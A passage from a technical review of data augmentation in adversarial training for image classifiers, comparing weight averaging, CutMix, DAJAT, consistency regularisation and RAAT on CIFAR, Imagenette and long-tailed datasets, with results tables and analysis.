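Rebuffi and colleagues set the decay rate $\tau$ to 0.999 and tested the averaged weights $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$. The average gives older weights gradually less influence. With this weighting, the average age of the weights included is about 1,000 updates, or roughly ten epochs of CIFAR-10 with batches of 512. Training does not use the averaged weights.

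Their hypothesis is that averaging helps most when successive checkpoints are equally robust but make mistakes on different images. The averaged network then works like a panel of networks that pool their predictions. Suppose checkpoint $\theta_k$ has a share $w_k$ in the average, so that $\theta' = \sum_k w_k\theta_k$ and the shares add up to one. To first order, pooling the outputs gives

$$\sum_k w_k f_{\theta_k}(x) \ \approx\ f_{\theta'}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta'}(x)\cdot\sum_k w_k(\theta_k-\theta') \ =\ f_{\theta'}(x),$$

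because the last sum is zero. A single averaged network can therefore stand in for the whole panel, as long as the checkpoints are close enough together for the approximation to hold.

The results for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, under AA+MT, show how much averaging can change a comparison:

| Augmentation | Latest weights | Averaged weights | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 | +7.5 |
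| Padded crop | 53.66 | 54.44 | +0.8 |
| CutMix | 52.53 | 57.50 | +5.0 |

Without averaging, CutMix is 1.1 points worse than the padded crop, but with averaging it is 3.1 points better. CutMix prevents robust overfitting on this network, so the late checkpoints all remain useful, whereas with the padded crop they get steadily worse.

The first row does not fit the hypothesis, because training without augmentation overfits most yet gains most from averaging. One possible reason is that its best checkpoint comes very early. In a similar experiment by Tack and colleagues, robust accuracy without augmentation rose only during the first 5% of training. The learning rate is still high at that stage and the weights fluctuate, so averaging may just be smoothing out noise.

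Rebuffi and colleagues looked directly for the supposed variety among checkpoints. They took three checkpoints with about the same robust accuracy from one CutMix run and found that, of the 10,000 test images, each failed on an average of 888 that the other two got right. A vote would correct those errors but lose the images that only one checkpoint gets right, so the count alone does not prove that pooling helps. They therefore also pooled the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks, which raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points to 56.35%. Pooling two padded-crop networks gave 55.69%, a gain of 2.0 points over the unaveraged figure in the table.

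Varying the decay rate $\tau$ gave the most specific support. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising as $\tau$ increased. With the padded crop, it peaked at $\tau = 0.9925$, where the weights being averaged have a mean age of only about 1.4 epochs, because a longer average includes checkpoints that have already overfitted. The main comparison used $\tau = 0.999$ for both, so some of CutMix's 3.1-point advantage may come from a decay rate that suits it better.

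The decay rate also needs adjusting for a small dataset. With 5,000 images and batches of 512, an epoch has about ten updates, so $\tau = 0.999$ averages over roughly 100 epochs. A value near 0.99 restores the ten-epoch average.

### CutMix on other datasets

With averaging in both cases, CutMix also beat the padded crop on datasets with fewer images per class:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
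|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 84.32 → 86.09 | 54.44 → 57.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 59.05 → 62.97 | 28.75 → 30.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 59.65 → 65.76 | 30.62 → 33.24 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 53.27 → 53.69 | 21.83 → 23.83 |

The gains in percentage points are smaller on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but they are at least as large relative to the baseline. AA+MT slightly overestimates robustness on CIFAR-100, where the smaller CutMix network had 29.80% robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack.

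How well CutMix works depends heavily on other training details. Addepalli and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with CutMix and reached 49.18% accuracy under the GAMA attack. Replacing its smooth activation function, Swish, with the more common ReLU lowered this to 46.60%. Applying weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to the normalisation layers as well lowered it to 36.36%. These two choices probably explain much of the disagreement about CutMix on small networks.

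The length of training may matter too. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs. In a 110-epoch run of their recipe on a WRN-34-10, which they supplied to Addepalli and colleagues, CutMix reached 57.60% accuracy under 40-step PGD, only 0.7 points above ordinary TRADES (56.92%), although PGD may not rank the two reliably.

### How DAJAT works

Addepalli and colleagues blame AutoAugment's failure on the shift between augmented and test images, and they designed DAJAT ("Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training") to let a network learn from both kinds of image without confusing them. One training step goes as follows:

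1. The program makes one copy of each image with flips and crops, called the simple view, and $T$ copies with AutoAugment followed by flips and crops, called strong views. The recommended $T$ is 2.
2. It attacks each view separately, with only two gradient steps. The perturbation limit rises in a straight line over the course of training and reaches 8/255 in the last epoch, while the learning rate falls along a cosine curve.
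3. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the TRADES loss on the simple views. This is AWP, and leaving out the strong views saves computation.
4. It computes the full loss at the shifted weights and uses the gradient to update the original ones.

The program also keeps a running average of the weights for testing. With $x_0$ as the simple view and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ as the strong ones, the full loss is

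$$L = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{a=0}^{T} L_{\text{TRADES}}(x_a) \;+\; \mu\cdot\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{a=0}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_a)\,\|\,M\big), \qquad M = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{a=0}^{T} f_\theta(x_a).$$

The second part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predictions for the unattacked views lie from their average $M$. It is zero when the predictions are the same. With two classes, if the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 in one view and 0.5 in another, the divergence is about 0.10. The best weight $\mu$ was between 1 and 3.

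All views pass through the same convolutional layers, but simple and strong views use different batch-normalisation layers. Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch during training and from running averages of those batch values during testing. AutoAugment changes an image's colours and contrast so much that one set of these values may suit neither kind of view. The extra layers add only 0.05% to the number of parameters and are discarded after training, because test images use the layers for simple views.

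### What the DAJAT ablations show

The next table gives the effect of sharing the normalisation layers and of removing the Jensen-Shannon term. Robust accuracy is under GAMA on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Strong views | Normalisation layers | Jensen-Shannon term | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3 | separate | yes | 86.67 | 51.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | separate | no | 85.31 | 51.67 |
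| ResNet-18 | 3 | shared | yes | 86.68 | 43.57 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | shared | no | 75.64 | 4.20 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 | separate | yes | 88.90 | 57.22 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 | shared | yes | 89.08 | 53.86 |

Separate layers are essential to DAJAT, although sharing them lowers the wide network's robust accuracy by less than half as many points as the small network's. With the Jensen-Shannon term in place, sharing hardly changes clean accuracy, so the damage would not show up in a test without an attack. When the layers are separate, the term adds about one point of clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

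Simple and strong views shared one set of normalisation layers in the ordinary ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment on half of each batch, and it still matched the baseline's robust accuracy. The fall to 4.20% must therefore depend on how DAJAT combines the views, but its exact cause is unclear.

On the WRN-34-10, separating either the running averages (56.91%) or the learned scales and shifts (57.01%) was enough. Using the layers for strong views on ordinary test images was much more harmful, lowering the same network's robust accuracy to 44.45%.

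The rising limit serves a different purpose: it makes the two-step attack, which takes little compute, safe to use. With a fixed limit of 8/255, a large network can learn to distort its loss surface so that two steps no longer find the harmful perturbations. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the network seem robust in training but fail against a stronger attack. Starting with a small limit avoids this, and the learning rate is low by the time the limit is large. On the WRN-34-10, DAJAT ended at 47.30% with a fixed limit and 57.22% with a rising one. On the ResNet-18, the difference was only 0.3 points. The rising limit may be unnecessary for someone with enough compute to run ten attack steps.

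### How much of DAJAT's gain comes from AutoAugment?

Addepalli and colleagues also replaced AutoAugment with other augmentations. The table compares using each one alone, on every image, with using it for DAJAT's two strong views. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 under GAMA:

| Augmentation | Alone | As DAJAT's strong views |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and padded crop | 82.41 / 50.00 | 83.62 / 51.09 |
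| Cutout | 82.38 / 50.14 | 85.11 / 51.60 |
| Colour jitter | 82.98 / 48.82 | 84.85 / 51.62 |
| AutoAugment | 82.54 / 48.11 | 85.99 / 51.71 |
| RandAugment | 82.48 / 44.66 | 85.47 / 51.33 |
| MixUp | 79.08 / 45.07 | 84.24 / 50.01 |
| CutMix | 79.03 / 41.57 | 81.64 / 49.50 |

DAJAT makes nearly every augmentation policy useful. RandAugment loses more than five points on its own but slightly beats the baseline with DAJAT, so choosing operations carefully matters much less.

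But the right comparison for AutoAugment is the first row, where DAJAT uses extra flipped and cropped copies instead and reaches 51.09% robust accuracy. AutoAugment adds another 2.4 points of clean accuracy but only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, which is too little to be sure of with 10,000 test images. With only one extra view, robust accuracy is 51.23% with AutoAugment and 51.30% with flipping and cropping. In a separate ablation, two flipped and cropped copies reached only 49.88%, possibly because they shared normalisation layers. AutoAugment's benefit for DAJAT's clean accuracy is therefore well supported, but its contribution to robustness is small or uncertain.

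Comparisons with other training methods give a similar picture. Under AutoAttack, after 110 epochs on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Method | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES with AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.23 |
| ResNet-18 | DAJAT | 85.99 | 51.48 | 16.33 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES with AWP | 85.10 | 55.87 | 23.27 |
| WRN-34-10 | DAJAT | 88.90 | 56.96 | 19.73 |

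DAJAT does better than TRADES with AWP at the perturbation limit it trained for, 8/255, but clearly worse at twice that limit. TRADES with AWP also catches up at 8/255 if it trains for longer. With weight averaging and 200 epochs, its ResNet-18 reached 51.45% robust accuracy, practically the same as DAJAT after 110 epochs, though its clean accuracy was still four points lower. A longer DAJAT run with more attack steps towards the end restored a lead of about one point on the ResNet-18 and 1.6 points on the WRN-34-10. DAJAT's advantage is larger on Imagenette, which has far fewer images.

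### Consistency regularisation

Tack and colleagues make two AutoAugment copies of each image and attack both. If $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are the attacked copies, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_1'),y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_2'),y\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat f_\theta(x_1')\,\|\,\hat f_\theta(x_2')\big).$$

The last term is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence, usually with $\lambda = 1$. The hat means that the network's raw scores are doubled before they become probabilities. This sharpens the predictions, which offsets the low confidence that adversarially trained networks tend to have.

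Comparing attacked copies is useful because an attack reveals something about the image. In 77% of successful attacks, the network mistook the image for the class it had already considered the most likely wrong answer. If a truck looks a little like a car, the network should therefore mistake it for a car in both copies. If it mistakes one copy for a car and the other for a ship, it is probably relying on accidental details.

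Comparing the unattacked copies raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01% but lowered robust accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.18% to 53.11%. Comparing the attacked copies raised both, to 86.45% and 56.38%. DAJAT compares unattacked views, but its TRADES loss also penalizes differences between the model's predictions on each attacked view and on its unattacked version, which may be why the comparison does no harm there.

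Under AutoAttack, the whole method changed robust accuracy as follows. The baselines use only flips and crops:

| Dataset and network | Training loss | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD | 47.63 → 49.05 | 40.43 → 48.57 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.32 → 49.01 | 46.32 → 47.68 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | PGD | 51.24 → 54.08 | 45.62 → 52.36 |
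| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 53.02 → 53.11 | 46.17 → 51.94 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD | 25.38 → 25.52 | 19.85 → 24.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD | 16.03 → 16.90 | 9.63 → 15.69 |

The gains at the end of training are large in every setting, but most of them disappear when compared with an early-stopped baseline. With TRADES, there is no gain at the best checkpoint on the smaller network and almost none on the wide one.

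Even the remaining gains may come from AutoAugment and not from the consistency term. Tack and colleagues separated the two effects only under PGD, where the term added 1.2 points. Other groups have tested AutoAugment without the term under AutoAttack. On the PreAct ResNet-18, Li and Spratling measured 49.15% at the best checkpoint, against 49.05% with the term. On the WRN-34-10, Li and colleagues measured 54.60%, against 54.08% with the term. On both networks, the term seems to add nothing to robust accuracy, but clean accuracy is about two points higher with it. These comparisons are across studies, so differences of half a point mean little.

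Tack and colleagues suspect that AutoAugment makes images too hard for TRADES, which then lowers the model's confidence. When they used flips and crops for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment for the last 100, TRADES reached 48.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.03% when they used AutoAugment throughout. The early-stopped baseline was still higher, at 49.32%.

When they added a simple view to the comparison, robust accuracy under PGD at the end of training was only 48.08%, against 56.38% with two AutoAugment views. Their network had a single set of normalisation layers, so the lower accuracy could come from the conflict that DAJAT avoids by using separate layers. Testing with separate layers would show whether it does.

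### What a recent method uses

Not all newer methods use strong augmentation. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAAT, which uses only flips and padded crops. Like Tack and colleagues' method, RAAT attacks two augmented copies of each image. It then blends the attacked copies pixel by pixel and trains the network to make its predictions for the blend match a blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. For images very close to a decision boundary, RAAT uses a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. In the paper's experiments, weakening the attack on those images raised clean accuracy and barely affected robustness.

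Their baselines include a rerun of Tack and colleagues' method with flips and crops in place of AutoAugment, to test the consistency term without a strong policy. On CIFAR-10, the term raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18's best checkpoint from 46.74% to 47.72%, but a WRN-28-10's accuracy fell from 50.96% to 50.83%. The term therefore has at most a modest effect on robustness by itself.

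RAAT reached 47.94% and 51.76% on the same two networks. A version with weight averaging, built on another group's code, reached 51.65% on a PreAct ResNet-18, compared with 49.89% for weight averaging alone. This accuracy is about one percentage point higher than IDBH and AROID achieved on this type of network without averaging. Better training with simple augmentation can evidently match a carefully chosen augmentation policy. Wang and colleagues did not vary the augmentation in their ablations, so it is unknown whether AutoAugment or IDBH would improve RAAT.

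They also give a theoretical argument for consistency terms. They show that in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, about $\sqrt d$ additional unlabelled images can close the gap between standard and robust learning. In practice, though, their unlabelled images are augmented copies of the training images, not independent new examples, so the theorem does not show that augmentation can close the gap.

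One method is not enough to establish a trend. Asante and colleagues, also in 2026, used IDBH in adversarial training, but only to decide which images to attack.

### Cost and combinations

Weight averaging adds little overhead, only memory for a second copy of the weights and one simple operation per weight at each update. The 400-epoch schedule that Rebuffi and colleagues used with it takes much more compute.

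Tack and colleagues' method doubles the cost per epoch but works nearly as well with half as many epochs. For DAJAT, Addepalli and colleagues measured the following times for one epoch of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 on two GPUs:

| Method | Attack steps per image | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step TRADES with AWP and a rising limit | 2 | 95 |
| PGD training | 10 | 182 |
| TRADES with AWP | 10 | 228 |
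| DAJAT, one strong view | 4 | 160 |
| DAJAT, two strong views | 6 | 219 |
| DAJAT, three strong views | 8 | 280 |

DAJAT with two strong views takes about as much compute as TRADES with AWP only because it uses so few attack steps per view. With ten steps for each of its three views, it would need five times as many steps as it does now.

The changes are easy to combine, but their gains are not additive. DAJAT includes weight averaging, which contributes only 0.3 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.2 on the WRN-34-10. The small gain is surprising if averaging works best without overfitting, since DAJAT barely overfits. The cosine schedule may be the reason, because it brings the learning rate close to zero and leaves the last checkpoints almost identical. Averaging also barely changed the robust accuracy of TRADES with AWP, which went from 49.87% to 49.67% on the ResNet-18 and from 55.69% to 55.87%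 on the WRN-34-10.

DAJAT can improve results when combined with other training losses. Adding it to HAT, which aims to better balance clean and robust accuracy, raised robust accuracy from 49.54% to 51.47% on the ResNet-18. DAJAT also works with CutMix if the rest of the training suits CutMix. On the PreAct ResNet-18 with Swish, CutMix alone reached 49.24%, and DAJAT with two CutMix views reached 52.22%. DAJAT has to omit the Jensen-Shannon term when it uses CutMix or MixUp, because the views no longer have the same label.

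### Networks without batch normalisation

Vision Transformers and some other networks use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation within each image and keeps no running averages. Strongly augmented images therefore cannot affect the statistics for simple ones, so part of the problem that DAJAT solves may not arise. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, in which AutoAugment raised the robust accuracy of their Vision Transformers by about a point on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette without any special layers.

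Weight averaging and the consistency term should carry over to Vision Transformers unchanged, since one acts only on the weights and the other only on the network's outputs. The rising limit should also carry over unchanged. The natural counterpart to DAJAT's separate layers is to give simple and strong views their own learned scales and shifts in each layer normalisation. On the WRN-34-10, separating only the scales and shifts kept nearly all of the benefit. But the experiments with all three methods used networks with batch normalisation, so anyone who applies them to a Vision Transformer should first check that they still beat AutoAugment alone.

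## What happens as the training set shrinks

Few experiments have tested strong augmentation in adversarial training on progressively smaller training sets. In the most direct one, Addepalli and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to class-balanced subsets of several sizes and trained a ResNet-18 on each. They compared DAJAT, which trains on one simple view and two AutoAugment views of every image, with a baseline that uses only flips and crops. DAJAT did better across the sizes, but only its lead in clean accuracy clearly grew as the data shrank. The two methods also differed in other ways, so DAJAT's lead can't be attributed to AutoAugment alone.

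### The subset experiment

DAJAT raised clean accuracy by 5 to 9 points over a baseline of TRADES with AWP and two attack steps, with a gain of 8.93 points when data were scarce. It raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points on average. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that the gains are larger with less training data.

Their results on the full dataset allow a check on that conclusion. The next table builds up from the baseline to DAJAT one step at a time, with robust accuracy under the GAMA attack:

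| Training on all 50,000 images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with a fixed perturbation limit | 80.63 | 49.63 |
| Rising perturbation limit | 82.41 | 50.00 |
| Rising limit and two extra flipped and cropped views | 83.62 | 51.09 |
| DAJAT, with AutoAugment on the two extra views | 85.99 | 51.71 |

From the first row to the last, clean accuracy rises by 5.4 points and robust accuracy by 2.1. The clean gain matches the lower end of the reported range, so these are probably the full-size points on the plot. If so, the robust gain on the full dataset is well above the 1.3-point average, and the gains on the reduced sets must average less than 1.3. With $k$ sizes in the plot, including the full one, their average is

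$$\frac{1.3\,k - 2.1}{k-1},$$

which is 1.0 points for four sizes and 1.1 for six. One small subset could still have gained more than 2.1 points, but with four sizes the other two would then have gained only about 0.5 each. The claim of larger gains with less data therefore holds for clean accuracy but probably not for robust accuracy.

The larger gain in clean accuracy could still improve robustness, because increasing $\beta$ in the TRADES loss trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues on a wide network, giving up one point of clean accuracy added about 0.3 points of robust accuracy. At that rate, giving up the additional 3.6 points of clean accuracy in the low-data regime would add about one point of robust accuracy, which is roughly how much smaller the robust gain is there than on the full dataset. DAJAT's overall benefit may therefore be about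 the same at every dataset size, although nobody has measured this rate on a small dataset.

### How much of the gain comes from AutoAugment?

The experiment can't separate AutoAugment's effect from those of the other changes. On the full dataset, AutoAugment accounts for 2.4 of the 5.4 points gained in clean accuracy and 0.6 of the 2.1 points gained in robust accuracy. The rest comes from the rising limit and from training on three views of each image instead of one. If AutoAugment's share of the robust gain were the same on the subsets, it would add about 0.3 points there, too little to detect on the CIFAR-10 test set.

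Its share could also be quite different. Flipped and cropped views add little variety once the network has seen most versions of each image, which happens sooner with few images and many epochs. AutoAugment produces far more versions. Running the configuration in the third row of the table on each subset would show whether the share is different, without the full factorial design described earlier.

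Some of DAJAT's 8.93-point gain in clean accuracy may also reflect a baseline that had not finished learning. The paper's standard schedule of 110 epochs gives only about 4,300 weight updates on 5,000 images in batches of 128. DAJAT learns more from each update because it uses three views of every image in the batch. On the full dataset, doubling the epochs for the single-view version with a rising limit raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.3. A short schedule likely holds the baseline back more on a small subset than on the full dataset.

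### What the gain is worth in images

A gain of 1.3 points is easier to judge next to the effect of collecting more images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of provably robust networks, cites Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a proof rules out every successful perturbation.

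If robust accuracy rises by $s$ points with every doubling, a gain of $G$ points is worth as much as multiplying the dataset by

$$m = 2^{G/s}.$$

With $s = 5$ and $G = 1.3$, $m$ is 1.2, so DAJAT would help about as much as 20% more images. AutoAugment's gain of 0.6 points on the full dataset would match about 9% more images. Going from 5,000 images to 50,000 is 3.3 doublings, which would add about 17 points at this rate, and DAJAT's average gain would be less than a tenth of that. The rate for adversarial training under an actual attack may differ from the certified rate, but it would have to be several times smaller for DAJAT to replace most of the missing images.

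### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette

Addepalli and colleagues also point to CIFAR-100 and Imagenette as evidence that augmentation works best with little data. The table compares a ResNet-18 trained on a single flipped and cropped view with one trained by DAJAT. Both used two attack steps and a rising limit, and robust accuracy is under AutoAttack. The last column gives the share of correctly classified images that also withstand the attack:

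| Dataset | Images | Per class | Clean | Robust | Robust gain | Share that withstand the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 82.41 → 85.99 | 49.80 → 51.48 | +1.7 | 60.4% → 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 62.05 → 66.84 | 26.10 → 27.32 | +1.2 | 42.1% → 40.9% |
| Imagenette | 9,469 | about 950 | 82.34 → 86.01 | 56.96 → 62.31 | +5.4 | 69.2% → 72.4% |

CIFAR-100 has the fewest images per class and the smallest gain in robust accuracy. Imagenette has about twice as many images per class, and its gain was over four times as large. The difference in gain between the two CIFAR datasets is small enough to be chance. Imagenette's gain is too large to be chance, since the standard error of a paired gain on its 3,925 test images is roughly 0.6 points.

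Other methods also gained fewer points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. AROID gained 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, while CutMix with weight averaging gained 1.8 and 3.1 with a WRN-28-10. As a percentage of the baseline's robust accuracy, however, the gains are about as large or slightly larger on CIFAR-100, because the baseline there is only about half as high.

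On both CIFAR datasets, DAJAT's network classified more clean images correctly, but a slightly smaller share of those stayed correct under attack (last column of the table). The gain in robust accuracy therefore came entirely from higher clean accuracy. On Imagenette, clean accuracy rose and so did the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

### Why images per class does not predict the gain

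Rearranging the formula for $m$ gives $G = s\log_2 m$, which helps explain the mismatch. The gain depends on how much the augmentation multiplies the data ($m$) and how quickly robust accuracy improves with more data ($s$). The number of images per class doesn't determine either of these by itself.

On CIFAR-100, the network can learn general features from all 50,000 training images, but it has only 500 images per class to learn how each class differs from the others. This is hard because many classes are very similar, such as maple and oak trees, and an attacker only needs to push an image into the nearest of 99 wrong classes. Tilting or recolouring a maple image gives the network no new information about how maples differ from oaks, and may even hide the details that separate them.

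A network trained from scratch on Imagenette must learn all its features, including general ones such as edges, from fewer than 10,000 photographs. Augmentation can help it learn the general features, because a rotated or darkened photograph still contains edges. The total number of images therefore fits the three results better than the number per class does.

Three datasets are too few to confirm this, and Imagenette differs in other ways. Its photographs have many more pixels, so they lose less detail than 32-by-32 images when rotated or sheared. Its ten classes include a church, a parachute and a fish, which remain easy to tell apart after strong distortion. With a larger network, WRN-34-10, DAJAT still gained more on CIFAR-10 (1.6 points) than on CIFAR-100 (1.1 points), so a lack of capacity probably does not limit the gain on CIFAR-100.

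A cleaner comparison would use CIFAR-10 cut to 500 images per class, the full CIFAR-100, and a ten-class subset of CIFAR-100. All three have 500 images per class and the same image size, but the full CIFAR-100 has 50,000 images and the other two have 5,000. If the gain from augmentation depends on the number of images per class, it should be similar in all three.

### Long-tailed training sets

In many real collections, a few classes have plenty of images and the rest have few. Researchers imitate this by removing images from a standard dataset. For $C$ classes numbered from 0, the usual rule keeps

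$$n_i = n_0\, r^{-i/(C-1)}$$

images of class $i$, where $r$ is the imbalance ratio between the largest and smallest class. With $r = 50$, CIFAR-10 shrinks to about 14,000 images, from 5,000 airplanes down to 100 trucks. The test set stays balanced.

Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, tested seven augmentations on such data. They first corrected the loss for the imbalance with the balanced softmax:

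$$L = -\log\frac{n_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\, e^{z_i}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. During training, the factor $n_i$ is 50 times larger for airplanes than for trucks, so the network has to raise its truck score by an extra $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ to fit the truck images. The factors are removed at test time, but the rare classes keep their higher scores. On a ResNet-18 with $r = 50$, this change alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.76% to 31.78% and clean accuracy from 49.35% to 68.89%.

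The augmentations then added the following gains, in percentage points, at the best checkpoint:

| Augmentation | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | +2.0 | +2.7 | +2.5 |
| AutoAugment | +2.7 | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| Cutout | −3.8 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| MixUp | −3.1 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| CutMix | −4.4 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| TrivialAugment | −1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| AugMix | −1.8 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

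Only RandAugment and AutoAugment raised both accuracies. The ranking under PGD was again misleading, with MixUp first. The small gains at the bottom of the table are uncertain, particularly because it shows several augmentations at the best strength found for each.

AutoAugment improved robust accuracy more on this smaller dataset than on the full, balanced CIFAR-10. With a WRN-34-10, it raised robust accuracy from 32.80% to 37.15%, a gain of 4.4 points. Li and colleagues measured a gain of 2.3 points on the full dataset with the same architecture. On the smaller networks, the gains were 1.9 and 0.9 points. This is the best sign so far that an augmentation policy can help more when there is less data. But the two studies used different losses and training lengths, and the smaller dataset is also imbalanced.

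Augmentation also reduced robust overfitting. Between the best and last checkpoints, the ResNet-18 lost 4.8 points of robust accuracy without augmentation and 0.8 with RandAugment. RoBal, an earlier method for long-tailed data, also overfit when Yue and colleagues trained it with the learning-rate schedule described in its paper. It had seemed not to overfit, which they traced to its published code. That code cut the learning rate to about $10^{-26}$ by the end, which effectively stopped training.

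### More imbalance and fewer images

Yue and colleagues also varied the imbalance ratio, which changes the size of the dataset too. The totals below follow from the formula for $n_i$. Accuracies are for a ResNet-18 without and with RandAugment:

| Ratio | Total images | Smallest class | Clean | AutoAttack | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,400 | 500 | 73.29 → 79.00 | 39.12 → 40.56 | +1.4 |
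| 20 | 17,000 | 250 | 71.89 → 75.84 | 36.74 → 37.78 | +1.0 |
| 50 | 14,000 | 100 | 68.89 → 70.86 | 31.78 → 34.24 | +2.5 |
| 100 | 12,400 | 50 | 62.03 → 66.85 | 28.01 → 30.00 | +2.0 |

Unlike the DAJAT experiment, this one changes only the policy, so the gains can be attributed to RandAugment. They average 1.2 points on the two larger sets and 2.2 on the two smaller ones. That difference is borderline given the usual error of about half a point in each gain, and the result for a ratio of 50 is favored because it uses the best of the strengths tried on that version. The range of sizes is also narrow, since the smallest set has 60% as many images as the largest. The table is good evidence that RandAugment still helps with 12,000 images, but only weak evidence that it helps more as the data shrink.

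The list of operations mattered too. Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize each lowered robust accuracy considerably when used alone in RandAugment, but without those three, the remaining 11 operations reached 32.12%, barely above the 31.78% baseline. Adding one of them back gave 32.5% to 32.8%, adding two gave 33.0% to 33.5%, and the full list reached 34.24%. On the full CIFAR-10, by contrast, Rebuffi and colleagues had gained a point by removing Solarize, Invert and Posterize. A list shortened on a large dataset may therefore not suit a small one. Variety may matter more when there are fewer images, or the full list may have done better because its strength was the only one tuned.

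### Do the rare classes benefit?

An average over classes can hide what happens to the rarest ones. Yue and colleagues found that augmentation improved robustness in nearly every class, and most clearly in the five smallest. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, give figures for CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10. Its ten rarest classes have only 50 to 62 training images each. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on those ten classes under 20-step PGD, for four training methods:

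| Method | Baseline | With RandAugment | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 8.0 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| REAT | 11.4 | 14.9 | 16.7 |
| Balanced softmax | 12.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| Self-distillation | 17.9 | 17.2 | 18.0 |

REAT gives rare classes more weight when it creates adversarial images. Self-distillation first trains a teacher network on a rebalanced version of the dataset. It then trains a second network on all the images, using the balanced softmax and the teacher's predictions.

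With the balanced softmax, both policies raised accuracy under PGD on the rare classes by at least four points. The gain over all 100 classes was almost the same, 4.1 points with RandAugment and 4.7 with AutoAugment, so the rare classes gained more than the others only relative to their low starting accuracy. Their clean accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 1.1 points, respectively. The true robust gains are probably smaller, because over all classes only 60% to 70% of the PGD gain remained under AutoAttack. If the same fraction held for the rare classes, their gain would be 2.5 to 3 points.

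The policies had no detectable effect on the rare classes with RoBal or self-distillation. The ten rare classes have only 1,000 test images between them, so the changes, at most 1.3 points, are too small to distinguish from zero. RoBal's clean accuracy on the rare classes was only 18.4%, against 33.1% for the balanced softmax, which suggests that its loss still favoured the common ones. Self-distillation without a policy did better than the balanced softmax with one. For someone concerned with a few rare classes, correcting the loss and rebalancing the data should come before choosing a policy.

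A class's robustness depends on its intrinsic difficulty as well as its number of images, as Cho and colleagues note. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the least robust class was cats, which had about 1,360 images, even though six other classes had only 100 to 880. Cats are also weak in balanced datasets.

### Imbalance is not the same as scarcity

Imbalance does harm even when data are unlimited. Cho and colleagues prove this for two classes whose images have $d$ independent Gaussian features, with means of $+\eta$ for the common class and $-\eta$ for the rare one and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier under attack has a robust error on the rare class of

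$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt d\,(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt d\,(\eta-\epsilon)}\right).$$

The first term is the distance from the attacked images to a decision boundary halfway between the classes. The second term moves the boundary towards the rare class, because an uncertain image is more likely to belong to the common one. An attack weakens the evidence in each image, so the best robust classifier relies more on how common each class is. The best ordinary classifier has $\eta$ instead of $\eta-\epsilon$ in the second denominator, so its boundary shifts less.

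Suppose $\sqrt d\,\eta = 3$ and $\sqrt d\,\epsilon = 1$. With balanced classes, the robust error is 2.3%. With $r = 50$, the robust error on the rare class rises to 15% for the robust classifier but only 9% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training can therefore make a rare class less robust than ordinary training would. Cho and colleagues saw the same reversal on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 2/255.

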